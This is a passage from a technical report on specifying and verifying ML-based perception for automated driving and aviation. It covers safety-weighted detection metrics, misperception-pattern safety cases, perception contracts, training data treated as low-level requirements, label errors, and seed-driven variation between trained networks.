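Errors in a box's position raise the same problem. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows a truck ahead of an automated car with two imperfect boxes around it. The boxes have the same IoU and the same translation error (the distance between the centres of the box and the truck), but one places the truck further away than it is and leaves its rear end uncovered.

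An earlier paper, *USC* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), has a similar pair of boxes, with an IoU of about 0.7 and an error of about 1.6 metres. A 10-metre truck gives nearly the same figures if its predicted box is the right size but 1.6 metres too near or too far away. In both cases, the predicted and true boxes overlap for 8.4 metres and together cover 11.6 metres, so the IoU is 0.72. If the car plans to stop 1 metre behind the predicted box, it stops 2.6 metres behind the truck when the box is too near, but hits the truck when the box is too far away.

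Liao and colleagues therefore proposed a score that favours errors in one direction. It is the product of two quantities. The first is the share of the object's outline, as seen from the car, that the output box covers. The second is the geometric mean of three distance ratios, taken at the object's nearest corner and its leftmost and rightmost visible corners. Each ratio is the true distance divided by the distance in the output, capped at 1. If the truck's rear is 20 metres ahead, the box that is too near scores 1. The box that is too far away covers about 86 per cent of the outline and has a mean distance ratio of 0.93, so it scores about 0.79.

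This coverage score leaves out objects without a matching box. To include them, Liao and colleagues average it with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which comes from a widely used collection of driving recordings. Half of NDS is mAP, and the other half comes from average errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes, such as whether a vehicle is parked.

### Do better scores mean fewer collisions?

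In the 2022 study, Liao and colleagues tested the scores in a simulated car park. An automated car drove to a parking space while a pedestrian crossed its path, and it braked fully whenever its detector reported an object within braking range. They ran 12 camera-based detectors 100 times each, varying the pedestrian, the timing and the light. Then they calculated the correlation between each score and the collision rate across the 12 detectors. A correlation of 1 means the 12 points lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

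| Score | Correlation with collision rate (sign omitted) |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| Coverage score | 0.814 |
| Average of NDS and coverage score | 0.925 |

Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line fit to mAP would account for 49 per cent of the variation in collision rates, and a fit to the combined score for 86 per cent. The coverage score alone did hardly better than NDS. Liao and colleagues explain that the coverage score works well when the detector finds the pedestrian but misplaces the box, while NDS also reflects cases in which the detector misses the pedestrian entirely.

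With only 12 detectors, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.21 to 0.91 for mAP and from 0.75 to 0.98 for the combined score. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume 12 independent detectors, whereas ten were retrained copies of a single one. The task also favours cautious detectors. If a detector reported an obstacle everywhere, the car would never hit the pedestrian, but it would also never reach its parking space. The 2026 article repeats the four correlations without testing them on another task.

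An independent study, *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023), supports part of the result. It tested 16 detectors in a complete driving system in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic. NDS again correlated with driving performance better than average precision did. The study also tested scores that compare the route a planner chooses from the detector's output with the route it chooses from the objects' true positions. These scores seem closer to what matters, but Schreier and colleagues warn against relying on them alone.

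A different choice of score can change which system looks better. Liao and colleagues evaluated detectors that combine a car's sensors with roadside sensors. Adding roadside lidar to the car's lidar raised mAP, measured for objects in the car's view, from 57.0 to 67.5 per cent. When they replaced IoU with a version that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car, the same addition raised mAP only from 55.1 to 55.8 per cent. The roadside sensors helped the system find objects, but the system tended to place them slightly too far from the car.

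Even a well-correlated score does not give a number of collisions. Liao and colleagues attempt this conversion for an intersection with 5.48 collisions a year and estimate that roadside sensors would prevent 2.81 of them. They acknowledge strong assumptions, but one of these undermines the estimate. The formula requires a measure of how much collision rates differ between detectors, but they use the random variation in the yearly count, which would exist even if every car had the same detector. For an intersection with one collision a year, the formula predicts that the sensors would prevent 1.2 a year, which is more than occur.

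### A high score with a vehicle missing

Gamerdinger and colleagues describe a scene in which a car approaches an intersection and its detector misses a vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, a standard measure that combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), stays between 0.76 and 0.93 despite this miss. A detector that finds seven of eight vehicles without a false alarm has an F1 of 0.93, even if the eighth is about to hit the car.

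Their own score for object detection falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames as the vehicle approaches. The score weights each missed object by how soon it could collide with the car and how severe the collision would be, and counts the worst case 16 times. The urgency weight rises from close to 0 when a collision is 4 seconds away to close to 1 when it is 1 second away.

The example shows that this failure is possible, but not how often real detectors produce it. Gamerdinger and colleagues used statistical sensor models, which let them create the errors they wanted to study. They also say that ordinary scores and safety scores agree in most scenarios, because a detector that finds more objects usually finds more of the dangerous ones.

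Liao and colleagues conclude that NDS already reflects collision rates well. Kaul and colleagues tested three detection systems on two collections of recordings and found that 65 to 93 per cent of errors were below their thresholds for a critical error. Ordinary scores are therefore a reasonable way to discard poor detectors early. But a requirement that allows one failure in 100 million hours concerns the rare scenes in which the scores disagree, and agreement in most scenes is not evidence of how a detector performs in those rare ones.

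The share of harmless errors also depends heavily on how researchers decide whether a collision is possible. Kaul and colleagues' filter let through 98 per cent of missed objects, while a stricter one let through 2 per cent. In one dataset, about 90 per cent of the missed cars that required hard braking by their formula were not in the path of the car carrying the sensors. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding errors worth investigating, not for certifying a system.

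Those measures still give information about false alarms, which the collision tests leave out. One detector falsely detected more cars than another (40,172 against 36,239), but its false detections disappeared sooner, and a car braking for them would have lost a third less speed in total. Precision does not account for how long a false detection lasts.

Safety scores can also lose the intent of a requirement, because they depend on judgements. Gamerdinger and colleagues use a formula that gives a 30-year-old pedestrian hit at 30 km/h a 28 per cent probability of serious injury. Because this is below 50 per cent, they treat the collision as harmless to the pedestrian and give it a severity of 0.22. If a detector misses this pedestrian right in front of the car and no other object is critical, its object score is 0.78, which is in the range they label "good".

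*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier score with different priorities. It gives a missed object a factor of 0 if the collision would probably kill someone, and 0.9 if it would have almost no effect. On the same simulated accidents, this score averaged 0.51, which Gamerdinger and colleagues interpreted as a sign of severe accidents. Their newer object score averaged 0.70, and they concluded that detection was safe in most cases. Anyone who wants to use either score as a requirement must first decide which judgement matches the requirement's intent.

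### Training with a safety-weighted loss

A score only compares finished networks, but the loss determines what a network learns. The usual loss for a box adds up the errors in its position and size, so training corrects the two truck boxes equally strongly. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, changed this by giving more weight to the near side of each object. Seen from above, each point of the true box gets the weight

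(distance from the car to the centre of the box ÷ distance from the car to the point)^α.

With α = 2 and the truck's rear 20 metres ahead, the weight is 1.56 at the rear and 0.69 at the front. The weighted overlap replaces the ordinary overlap in IoU, with a matching change in the denominator. The box that is too near then scores about 0.77 and the box that is too far away about 0.67, whereas both had an ordinary IoU of 0.72. With a threshold of 0.7, only the nearer box would count as a detection. In training, this difference leads the network to place boxes nearer to the car.

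Liao and colleagues then added this loss to SparseDrive, a system that plans a path from camera images and whose parts are trained together. They trained each version ten times on the nuScenes recordings and averaged the results. The collision rate fell from 0.111 per cent to 0.086 per cent with α = 2, and to 0.078 per cent with α = 4, a reduction of 29.7 per cent. NDS also fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent, so a developer who chose between the versions by NDS would have picked one with more collisions.

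Training with the loss can improve safety without lowering accuracy. When Liao and colleagues retrained two ordinary camera detectors with it, both mAP and the combined safety score rose by about one percentage point or less. They had also found in 2024 that the loss could raise mAP on another set of recordings.

The result for SparseDrive is promising, but the collision rates are low and the article doesn't report the spread across the ten runs, so it is hard to judge how much of the reduction is due to chance. The collisions were also found by comparing planned paths with recorded traffic, without a car driving those paths. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that such offline scores for whole driving systems correlate poorly with results from simulated driving.

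Even if the reduction is real, a lower loss does not show that a requirement is met. The loss is an average over the training examples, and Liao and colleagues tried two values of α without deriving either from a limit on collisions. Because the loss also depends on distance alone, a car parked 5 metres away can count for more than one approaching from the side at 30 metres. They suggest adding time to collision, road layout and the intentions of other road users.

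### From crashes back to misperception patterns

Another approach starts from the crash and works back to the errors that could cause it. Salay and colleagues, whose calculation for a stopped car came up earlier, built this approach into a safety case template called ISCaP to fill a gap in existing safety cases. One published template includes a claim about the whole car, such as at most 89 crashes per million miles, and a claim about a detector, such as correctly identifying traffic lights in 87 per cent of images that contain them, but nothing in it connects the two numbers.

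The template begins with the hazard analysis of the whole car, which lists scenarios where a certain behaviour would cause a crash. For example, a car waiting to turn left might start to turn when an oncoming vehicle is too close. Engineers then use simulation and physical calculation to find which sequences of perception errors would produce that behaviour. The car might miss the oncoming vehicle for several frames or repeatedly misjudge its position. The set of all such sequences is a misperception pattern. Unlike recall, a pattern can include how many errors occur, in what order and where.

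For each pair of scenario and pattern, the probability of a crash is a product of three factors:

P(crash | scenario and pattern) × P(pattern | scenario) × P(scenario).

Engineers put an upper bound on each factor, multiply the bounds for each pair, and add up the products, plus a residual for crashes that no listed pattern covers. If every bound holds, the sum is an upper bound on the probability of a crash caused by misperception. This is a refinement in the strict sense, because the detailed claims together imply the claim about the car. Only the bounds rest on tests and other evidence.

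A separate claim has to establish that the pattern is complete for its scenario, meaning that no crash happens without it. Engineers can simulate many drives and look for crashes that don't contain the pattern.

The case study is the stopped car from the earlier calculation, in which a crash requires at least 14 missed frames, not necessarily consecutive. Salay and colleagues calculate the probability for each state, which is a snapshot of the drive taken ten times a second:

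| Factor | How they set the bound | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, given the scenario and the pattern | They assume that the pattern always causes a crash | 1 |
| At least 14 missed frames, given the scenario | Miss rates from recordings, with an allowance for sampling error and an assumption of independence | 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The scenario itself | One stopped car every 500 metres at 40 km/h | 0.0022 |
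| Product | | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

An hour contains 36,000 states, so the bound allows about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in roughly 126 hours. That is about 8,000 times the rate that Oboril and colleagues wanted for an automated car. This is an upper bound, and the true rate could be far lower. Most of it comes from the allowance for sampling error in the few crowded scenes. Even if crowded scenes had the same bound as ordinary ones, the overall bound would still allow one crash in about 1,100 hours. Salay and colleagues present the case study as a demonstration of the method and do not claim that this detector is safe enough.

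Developers can use the method to identify what to measure, which in this scenario is the share of frames in which the detector misses the vehicle directly ahead. The detector's accuracy on everything else is irrelevant here. After retraining the detector, developers only need to measure the lowest-level numbers again and recalculate the rest.

This works only if the rest of the car stays the same, because the 14 frames depend on its design. The tracking program drops a vehicle after nine misses, and the other five are frames without braking. Adding the two numbers assumes that the car brakes again as soon as the detector finds the vehicle. If the tracking program needed three detections to accept a vehicle as real, 12 misses could be enough. By the same binomial formula, the probability for ordinary scenes would then be about 20 times as high with the same detector. A planner that brakes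 later would also change the number of frames.

The case study also leaves out the error in the truck example. Salay and colleagues count a frame as missed only if no box matches the vehicle ahead, and they assume that the car knows the position and speed of every vehicle it detects. A box that is 1.6 metres too far away could therefore count as a success. Covering this error would require another pattern, with its own simulations and measurements.

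Nobody can be sure that the list of patterns is complete. Salay and colleagues suggest bounding the residual with a catalogue of scenarios that accounts for 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes in the United States. The remaining 0.6 per cent could then serve as a basis for the residual. They note that this assumes automated cars crash in the same ways as human drivers. That is doubtful here, because a person is unlikely to brake hard for a vehicle that does not exist. The case study covers one pattern and does not estimate the residual, so its final result is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ plus an unknown amount.

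### Perception contracts

A perception contract limits the error at every moment, so engineers don't have to list dangerous sequences. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) define it for a system with three parts. In state x and environment e, the perception component outputs h(x, e), such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. The controller g turns that output into steering and braking, and the function f gives the next state. Engineers also need a set R of safe states that the car can always stay in if it acts correctly.

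A contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable outputs. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x), for every state x in R and every environment e under consideration.
- Correctness: f(x, g(y)) is in R, for every state x in R and every output y in M(x).

If conformance and correctness both hold, a car that starts in R never leaves it. Conformance means that the output is acceptable, and correctness means that any acceptable output leads to another state in R, where the same argument applies. The proof needs no probabilities and no assumption that errors are independent.

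In the refinement rule, the contract is the specification S, and the controller and the physics of the car belong to the assumptions K. Proving correctness means showing that S and K together imply the requirement. Whether an error is acceptable can depend on the situation and on the error's direction. Close behind a truck, for example, a contract could accept a distance estimate that is 1.6 metres too short but reject one that is 1.6 metres too long.

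Engineers can also use a contract to find out where a system is safe. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates. Its algorithm adjusts the contract using both recorded data and the safety requirement. The resulting contract states the positions and environmental conditions in which the aircraft can land safely. The algorithm can also find conditions that may make landing unsafe, such as a low sun, which engineers could then exclude from the ODD.

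The car cannot use a contract directly while driving, because the contract starts from the true state, which the car does not know. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract. They work out every state that could have produced an output y, choose the riskiest one, and let the controller act as if the car were in that state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) had proposed a similar function, which maps a perceived value to its possible error.

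Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system stays in R if the perception component conforms to the contract, the controller is safe with perfect perception, and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in every less risky one. The third assumption is plausible for braking, since a car that brakes hard enough for a vehicle 10 metres ahead also brakes hard enough for one 20 metres ahead. It fails for steering if risk means distance from the lane centre, as in one of their examples. Steering right is safe for a car at the left edge of its lane but unsafe for a car on the right side that is slightly nearer the centre.

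The tests used a car in the CARLA simulator that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The 54 scenarios combined three stretches of road, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With two neural networks for perception, it was safe in the nine scenarios with clear weather but crashed or left its lane in the 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe and increased the average driving time by only 2.8 per cent.

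The theorem does not cover the other 12 runs because the networks did not conform to the contract. Miao and colleagues had trained another network to produce the reversed contract from about 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs. On test data, the set of possible states included the true one 91.2 per cent of the time, but the proof requires this every time. They found such violations in the logs and attribute the 12 failures to them. But unless the violations are concentrated in a few scenarios, many of the 33 successful runs must have contained some too, so violations alone may not explain why only these 12 failed.

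The choice of controller made a large difference to safety. Each controller ran in 15 scenarios with fog or rain, using the same perception networks and learned contract. The corrected car was safe in 6 scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and all 15 with the third. A contract, like a misperception pattern, is therefore evidence about the combination of perception and a particular controller.

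### Where the limits on error come from

Much of the related work focuses on proving correctness and needs a bound on perception error to start from. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) calculates which states a system can reach if perception errors stay within a given bound. The guarantee is formal, but if an engineer simply picks a plausible bound, it may not hold for the real perception component, whose errors could exceed that bound.

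*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) gets the bound from data. It treats the network's output as the true quantity, such as a car's position in its lane, plus an error. Conformal prediction then uses the errors on recorded examples to set a limit that new errors have a chosen probability of staying within. The limit can vary by state, so a detector that works well in the middle of the lane and badly at its edge does not need the larger limit everywhere. In its basic form, conformal prediction assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so the stated probability does not apply in fog if the recordings contain none.

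Another option is to replace the perception component with a model of it. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) trains a network to imitate what perception would output in each state, with extra inputs that represent unknown variation in the scene. The verification covers every output this model can produce. The result applies to the real system only if the model can also produce every output of the real component, and evidence for that again has to come from data.

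These methods also assume that engineers can separate perception from control and describe how the controller responds to each output. That is realistic for a car with a conventional planner, but a manufacturer that updates the planner would have to repeat the proof, even if the cameras and the detector stayed the same. Developers often choose a detector before the planner is finished. At that stage they can compute mAP or a safety-weighted score, but they cannot know which errors the finished car will tolerate.

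## Training data in the place of detailed requirements

Misperception patterns and perception contracts limit the errors a network may make, but they do not specify how to build a network that stays within those limits. Low-level requirements provide this detail for hand-written software, but a network learns its behaviour from examples, so the intent of a requirement reaches it mainly through the examples developers choose and the labels people give them.

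### Nine properties of data

Banks and Ashmore concluded that training data are an abstract form of low-level requirements. The data, the learning algorithm and the network's structure together determine what the network does, so developers should review the data as carefully as they would requirements. Banks and Ashmore identified nine properties of data that would serve the same purpose as the seven DO-178C checks on low-level requirements. Two of these properties serve more than one check.

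| Low-level requirements must | Training data must |
|---|---|
| Comply with the high-level requirements | Be sufficient; cover normal operation and faults |
| Be accurate and consistent | Be correct in form and meaning; not contradict themselves |
| Suit the computer that will run the software | Suit that computer |
| Be verifiable | Be verifiable |
| Conform to standards | Conform to standards |
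| Be traceable | Relate to the intent of the high-level requirements |
| Contain correct algorithms | Relate to that intent; be free of bias; be correct in form and meaning |

The first row changes the most. A reviewer can check whether a written low-level requirement complies with the high-level one above it. When recordings of landings replace the written requirements, only the whole collection can comply with "classify the landing status", and it must contain enough landings of enough kinds. Banks and Ashmore do not propose a measure of "enough".

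Their example is the drone from the first section, which has to detect that it has landed on rough ground. In this hypothetical case, developers record a light aircraft landing on various surfaces in various conditions. Such recordings are expensive, and hardly anyone would land with deliberately broken sensors, so the developers use a program to generate more landings artificially from the recordings.

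The artificial landings are harder to link to the requirement than the recorded ones, because they are examples of what the network has to detect only if they resemble what this drone's sensors would output. To judge that, a reviewer needs detailed knowledge of both the drone and the program that generated the landings. The program can also amplify a gap in the recordings. If nobody recorded a landing in heavy rain, it may produce thousands more with none in heavy rain. Banks and Ashmore suggest that developers who find such a gap may have to restrict where the drone can fly until they have more data.

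The data also have to cover faults. Banks and Ashmore suggest including landings in which the altimeter reads 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing, but not landings in which three of the four inputs fail at once. Including the altimeter faults trains the network to output "landed" even when the altimeter reading is high, which helps after a real landing but could make a false "landed" more likely in the air. The engineers of the thrust reversers faced the same trade-off each time they added an "or" to the landing condition.

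### A landing that resembles flight

The most instructive case is a very smooth landing on a wet surface. Reflections from the water can make the laser altimeter read too high, and a gentle touchdown produces little acceleration. The inputs then resemble those from a drone in flight, but the correct label is "landing". If the readings are practically the same in both situations, no network can label both correctly.

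Training continues despite such a contradiction. Suppose the data contain 100 moments with nearly identical readings, of which people labelled 90 "in the air" and 10 "landing". With the loss function from the first section, the average loss is lowest when the network gives "landing" a probability of 0.1. If the developers had recorded more wet landings and less level flight, the probability would be higher, even though the drone and its sensors would be the same. The A320's designers chose deliberately between the two kinds of error, but for the drone, the number of recordings of each kind determines the choice unless somebody notices.

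Banks and Ashmore propose looking for such contradictions statistically and adding a sensor to distinguish the cases if necessary. In the refinement rule, the contradiction shows that an assumption K is false, namely that acceleration, height and airspeed are enough to identify a landing. Data has an advantage over written requirements here, because a program can search data for conflicting labels but nobody can search a document for unwritten assumptions. However, the search can find this contradiction only if the data includes a smooth landing on a wet runway.

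The example is fictional, and Banks and Ashmore present the nine properties as a bare minimum. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), a working group with members from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other companies, similarly treat the dataset as part of the specification. The dataset complements the written requirements and is sometimes the only way to specify the function, so it should meet the standards for any specification, including completeness.

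A dataset's completeness depends on how well its examples represent the conditions of use, and Delseny and colleagues doubt that developers can demonstrate that the examples are representative. Showing that a sample represents a population requires knowing how the population is distributed. The problem is manageable for X-ray images of the breast, which all show the same part of the body under controlled conditions and vary mainly with the patient's age, build and health. For video of open streets, Delseny and colleagues consider the same approach futile unless developers severely restrict the operational design domain (ODD). Developers can detect some unrepresentative datasets, but they cannot guarantee a representative one. Delseny and colleagues also could not agree on whether the training data need to be representative or only the test data.

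### From a pedestrian crossing to 50 metres

Gauerhof and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed attempt to derive data requirements from a safety requirement. They start with the sentence that opens this report, "the car shall stop if a pedestrian is crossing," and apply it to an automated car on British roads in daylight and variable weather. The car has a camera that takes 30 images a second, and a neural network draws a box around each pedestrian. They assume that people cross only at the crossing, and they leave out the requirement that the car should not stop unnecessarily.

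They first derive three numbers that would apply to any detector, whether or not it used machine learning:

- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to it.
- It must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame in five.
- It must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position.

The 50 metres is meant to be the distance a car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road, slowing by 20 km/h every second. But at that rate the car stops in three seconds and about 25 metres, because its average speed while braking is 30 km/h. The figure may have come from assuming that the car travels at 60 km/h for all three seconds, which would give 50 metres.

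The requirement therefore contains an unstated margin of 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds at full speed, which gives the car the time it needs to confirm a detection before it brakes. However, losing 20 km/h every second means braking at 5.6 m/s², nearly as hard as the taxiing aircraft in Pai's emergency braking example. If passengers would find that uncomfortable, the car could use the whole 50 metres and brake half as hard, but then no time would be left for detection. An engineer who later changed the camera or the brakes would need to know whether the 50 metres was meant to allow time for detection or gentler braking.

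"Close to" the crossing means within one metre, and Gauerhof and colleagues assume that anyone further away will not start to cross before the car arrives. At 60 km/h the car takes three seconds to cover 50 metres, and a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about four metres in that time. Someone three metres from the crossing could therefore be on it when the car gets there. The first requirement does not cover this person, because it applies only when the car is 50 metres away. The permitted position error is 50 centimetres, so a detector may place a person who is 0.9 metres from the crossing at 1.4 metres. The next component would therefore have to treat everyone within 1.5 metres as close.

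The limit of one missed frame in five could apply to any five consecutive frames or only on average. Gauerhof and colleagues justify the limit by saying that the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. This supports the first reading, which rules out two misses in a row. Under the second, the detector could miss a pedestrian in nine consecutive frames of the 45 that the margin allows.

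### Requirements on images and labels

Gauerhof and colleagues then derive 14 requirements on the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Some follow closely from the three numbers. For instance, each labelled box must contain the whole pedestrian, because if an arm stuck out, a detector could seem to be within 50 centimetres of the true position when it was not. Huge boxes would also satisfy this rule, so no box may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest that fits.

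They compared these requirements with JAAD, a public collection of driving videos of pedestrians recorded in North America and Eastern Europe, and trained a detector on it. JAAD did not meet most of the requirements.

| Requirement on the data | What Gauerhof and colleagues found in JAAD |
|---|---|
| Crossings of types found in the UK | No British crossings, and none of the common push-button type |
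| Pedestrians of types who use UK crossings | Children and a man with a buggy, but nobody with a disability, an umbrella or a waterproof jacket, and too little variety of skin colour |
| Sufficient range of conditions | Some snow and rain, but no fog or sunset |
| Sufficient range of pedestrians | Various ages, heights and walking speeds, but nobody running |
| Sufficient range of distances | Mostly people very close to the car |
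| Sufficient range of equipment faults | None |
| Every pedestrian correctly labelled | No account of how anybody checked the labels |

They judged that JAAD met the requirement for images like those from the car's own camera, but they compared only resolution. They had introduced the requirement because lenses differ in distortion, darkening at the edges and colour fringes. They mention later that JAAD's footage came from consumer video cameras.

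The detector missed 29 per cent of pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, averaged over settings with different numbers of false alarms. It missed 47 per cent of people between 50 and 75 pixels tall, compared with 7 per cent of unobstructed people between 200 and 400 pixels tall. These results are from 2020 and for a small network, so they are weak evidence of what detectors can do now, but they show why the distance requirement matters. If the camera's 1,280 pixels span a field of view of 50 degrees, a person 1.7 metres tall appears about 47 pixels tall at 50 metres, so the people the car most needs to detect would be smaller than anyone in the test results.

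Gauerhof and colleagues could not check the limit of one missed frame in five, because they did not have the software to follow pedestrians from frame to frame. Their data requirements also omit the limit. They interpret it as a need to avoid missing pedestrians, and derive from this that people must label every pedestrian correctly. Correct labels help, but a network trained on perfect labels can still miss half the people in the images. Likewise, a detector probably needs data that satisfy all 14 requirements to perform well, but satisfying them does not guarantee that it will, so they are not a valid refinement.

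### What "sufficient range" leaves open

Five of the 14 requirements call for a "sufficient" range of something. That wording is reasonable in a first draft, but a low-level requirement is supposed to define what is sufficient, and these leave that decision to whoever collects the data. One developer might consider three foggy mornings sufficient, while another might want fog at every distance and with every kind of clothing. Both datasets would comply, but the resulting networks could behave differently in fog.

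Even a condition that appears in the data may appear in only one form. JAAD includes images with snow on the ground, but Gauerhof and colleagues point out that it lacks falling snow, which hides people. A developer could tick "snow" off a checklist without noticing this gap, because the data includes snow and the detector missed 39 per cent of small, unobstructed figures in the snowy images, compared with 47 per cent in the whole set.

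They also suggest a better way to decide what is sufficient. If the detector does worse on groups of people than on individuals, developers should add more images of groups to the training data. The data is then sufficient when the network performs as required on that category, which developers can measure. This works for categories that developers have named and have enough test images of. Gauerhof and colleagues noticed that umbrellas were missing because they compared the videos with what they knew about the British climate, not because a requirement mentioned umbrellas. So the written requirements were useful mainly as a reason to check the data for what was missing.

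### Labels as unwritten decisions

When annotators label training data, they settle questions that the requirement left open, often without knowing what the requirement was for. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes about labelling for automated driving. In this industry, one company often labels the data, another trains the network and a third builds the car.

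Saeeda and colleagues identified 18 recurring kinds of error. Some are slips, such as a badly drawn box. Others begin before anyone labels an image, with ambiguous instructions or annotators who do not know the purpose of the data. One expert recalled uncertainty over whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted as relevant. Another observed that guidelines cannot cover unusual cases nobody has foreseen. A third said that annotators get no feedback while labelling, so they repeat their mistakes. The interviews show which kinds of error occur but not how often, and the researchers dropped any kind that came up three times or fewer, which could exclude rare but dangerous ones.

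*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) compared the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used collection of driving recordings, with carefully made new ones and found at least 18 per cent missing or inaccurate. Its partly automated method for finding such errors missed up to 66 per cent of them, and having careless annotators correct the labels could introduce more errors than it removed.

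When a person in an image is not labelled, training treats that part of the image as background. A network that gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 there incurs a loss of 2.30, the same as if it had given a labelled person a probability of only 0.1, and training adjusts the weights to lower the 0.9. One such image has little effect, but annotators tend to overlook the same kinds of people, such as small or half-hidden ones, and the repeated omissions teach the network to ignore them. Missing labels also distort test results, because a correct detection of an unlabelled person counts as a false alarm.

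The number of label errors found in a dataset depends on what counts as an error. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) counts a label in KITTI as missing if no original box overlaps the object with an IoU above 0.1, and notes that this threshold strongly affects which errors count as missing and which as misplaced. The totals also depend on the minimum object size and on how probable it must be that the object is a pedestrian. The safety requirement should state how sure people must be that a distant shape is a pedestrian before leaving it unlabelled counts as an error, because the answer depends on what the car should do when a shape might be a person.

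### Many networks fit the same data

Even complete data with perfect labels would not fully determine what the network does. Training usually starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and a different seed produces a different network. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that perform equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. If those networks behave differently on other data, chance determines which behavior the developers get.

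A standard model of an epidemic illustrates the idea. Each infected person initially infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 a day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but at the peak 30 per cent of the population is infected in the first and only 4.5 per cent in the second.

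D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet50, the image classifier mentioned earlier, 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the seed. On ordinary test images, the networks averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated ones compared with the other networks. The researchers also trained ten networks to detect an eye disease. The results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, although only 287 images came from that type of camera.

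Underspecification explains only part of the poor performance on pixelated images. Average accuracy on them fell from 76 to 20 per cent, a far larger change than the differences between seeds, so no choice of seed would have produced a network that handled such images well. Underspecification matters most when some of the networks would meet a requirement, others would not, and the developers cannot tell which kind they have.

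### Later results

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times and split the test images into two halves. The networks that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so their advantage on the first half was almost entirely luck. The training data therefore determine the average accuracy, as long as new images come from the same source.

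Training data do not determine a network's answer to each image. Among Jordan's fully trained networks, 36 per cent classified one test image correctly, and 61 per cent classified another correctly. These chance differences can affect whether a network meets a requirement about a particular pedestrian, but not whether it meets one on average accuracy. Jordan also confirmed that the networks differed substantially when the test images came from a different source.

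More recent work finds large differences in properties that ordinary tests do not measure. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, varying only the random seed. For each of 100 images, they used a verification program to try to prove that no tiny change to the pixels could alter the network's answer. Across the ten networks, the standard deviation was 0.057 percentage points for accuracy and 28.9 points for the share of images with a proof, which averaged 54 per cent. For networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the largest standard deviation in that share was 11.8 points.

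These networks are tiny, and 28.9 is the largest of several values for different sizes of change. The program also had only five minutes for each proof, so part of the variation may reflect how easy the networks are to analyse. Developers could train many networks and keep the one with the most proofs, since they need to certify only one. Le and Cao object that this may select a lucky result. When they split the 100 images in half, a network's results on the two halves agreed closely for digits but only weakly for Mars frost, so developers who choose a network this way should check it again on new images.

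*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that networks with similar accuracy could give conflicting answers on up to about half of the test cases. *PRISM* (2026) reports that the collision rates of a network that plans a car's path varied markedly between training runs, though it shows only two runs of each version. Because of this variation, the paper compares networks mainly by the distance between their planned paths and the recorded ones. This is sensible for a research comparison, but it replaces the collision rate, the quantity closest to the safety requirement, with one that is easier to measure reliably.

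*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models agree more often in their errors. If the same is true of perception networks, the seed may matter less as networks improve. But networks that make the same error are no closer to the intent of the requirement, and a second network would then be a poor backup for the first.

### Examples of a requirement, or a requirement?

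One objection to Banks and Ashmore's claim is that data are only examples of a requirement, and these results support it. A low-level requirement applies to every input, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a label gives the correct output for only one image. The training process determines what the network does with all other images.

For example, in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 networks on a million examples to recognise properly nested sequences of brackets. A sequence is properly nested if it has as many closing as opening brackets and, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. Every example satisfied both parts of this rule or neither, so a network could label them all correctly by checking only whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal.

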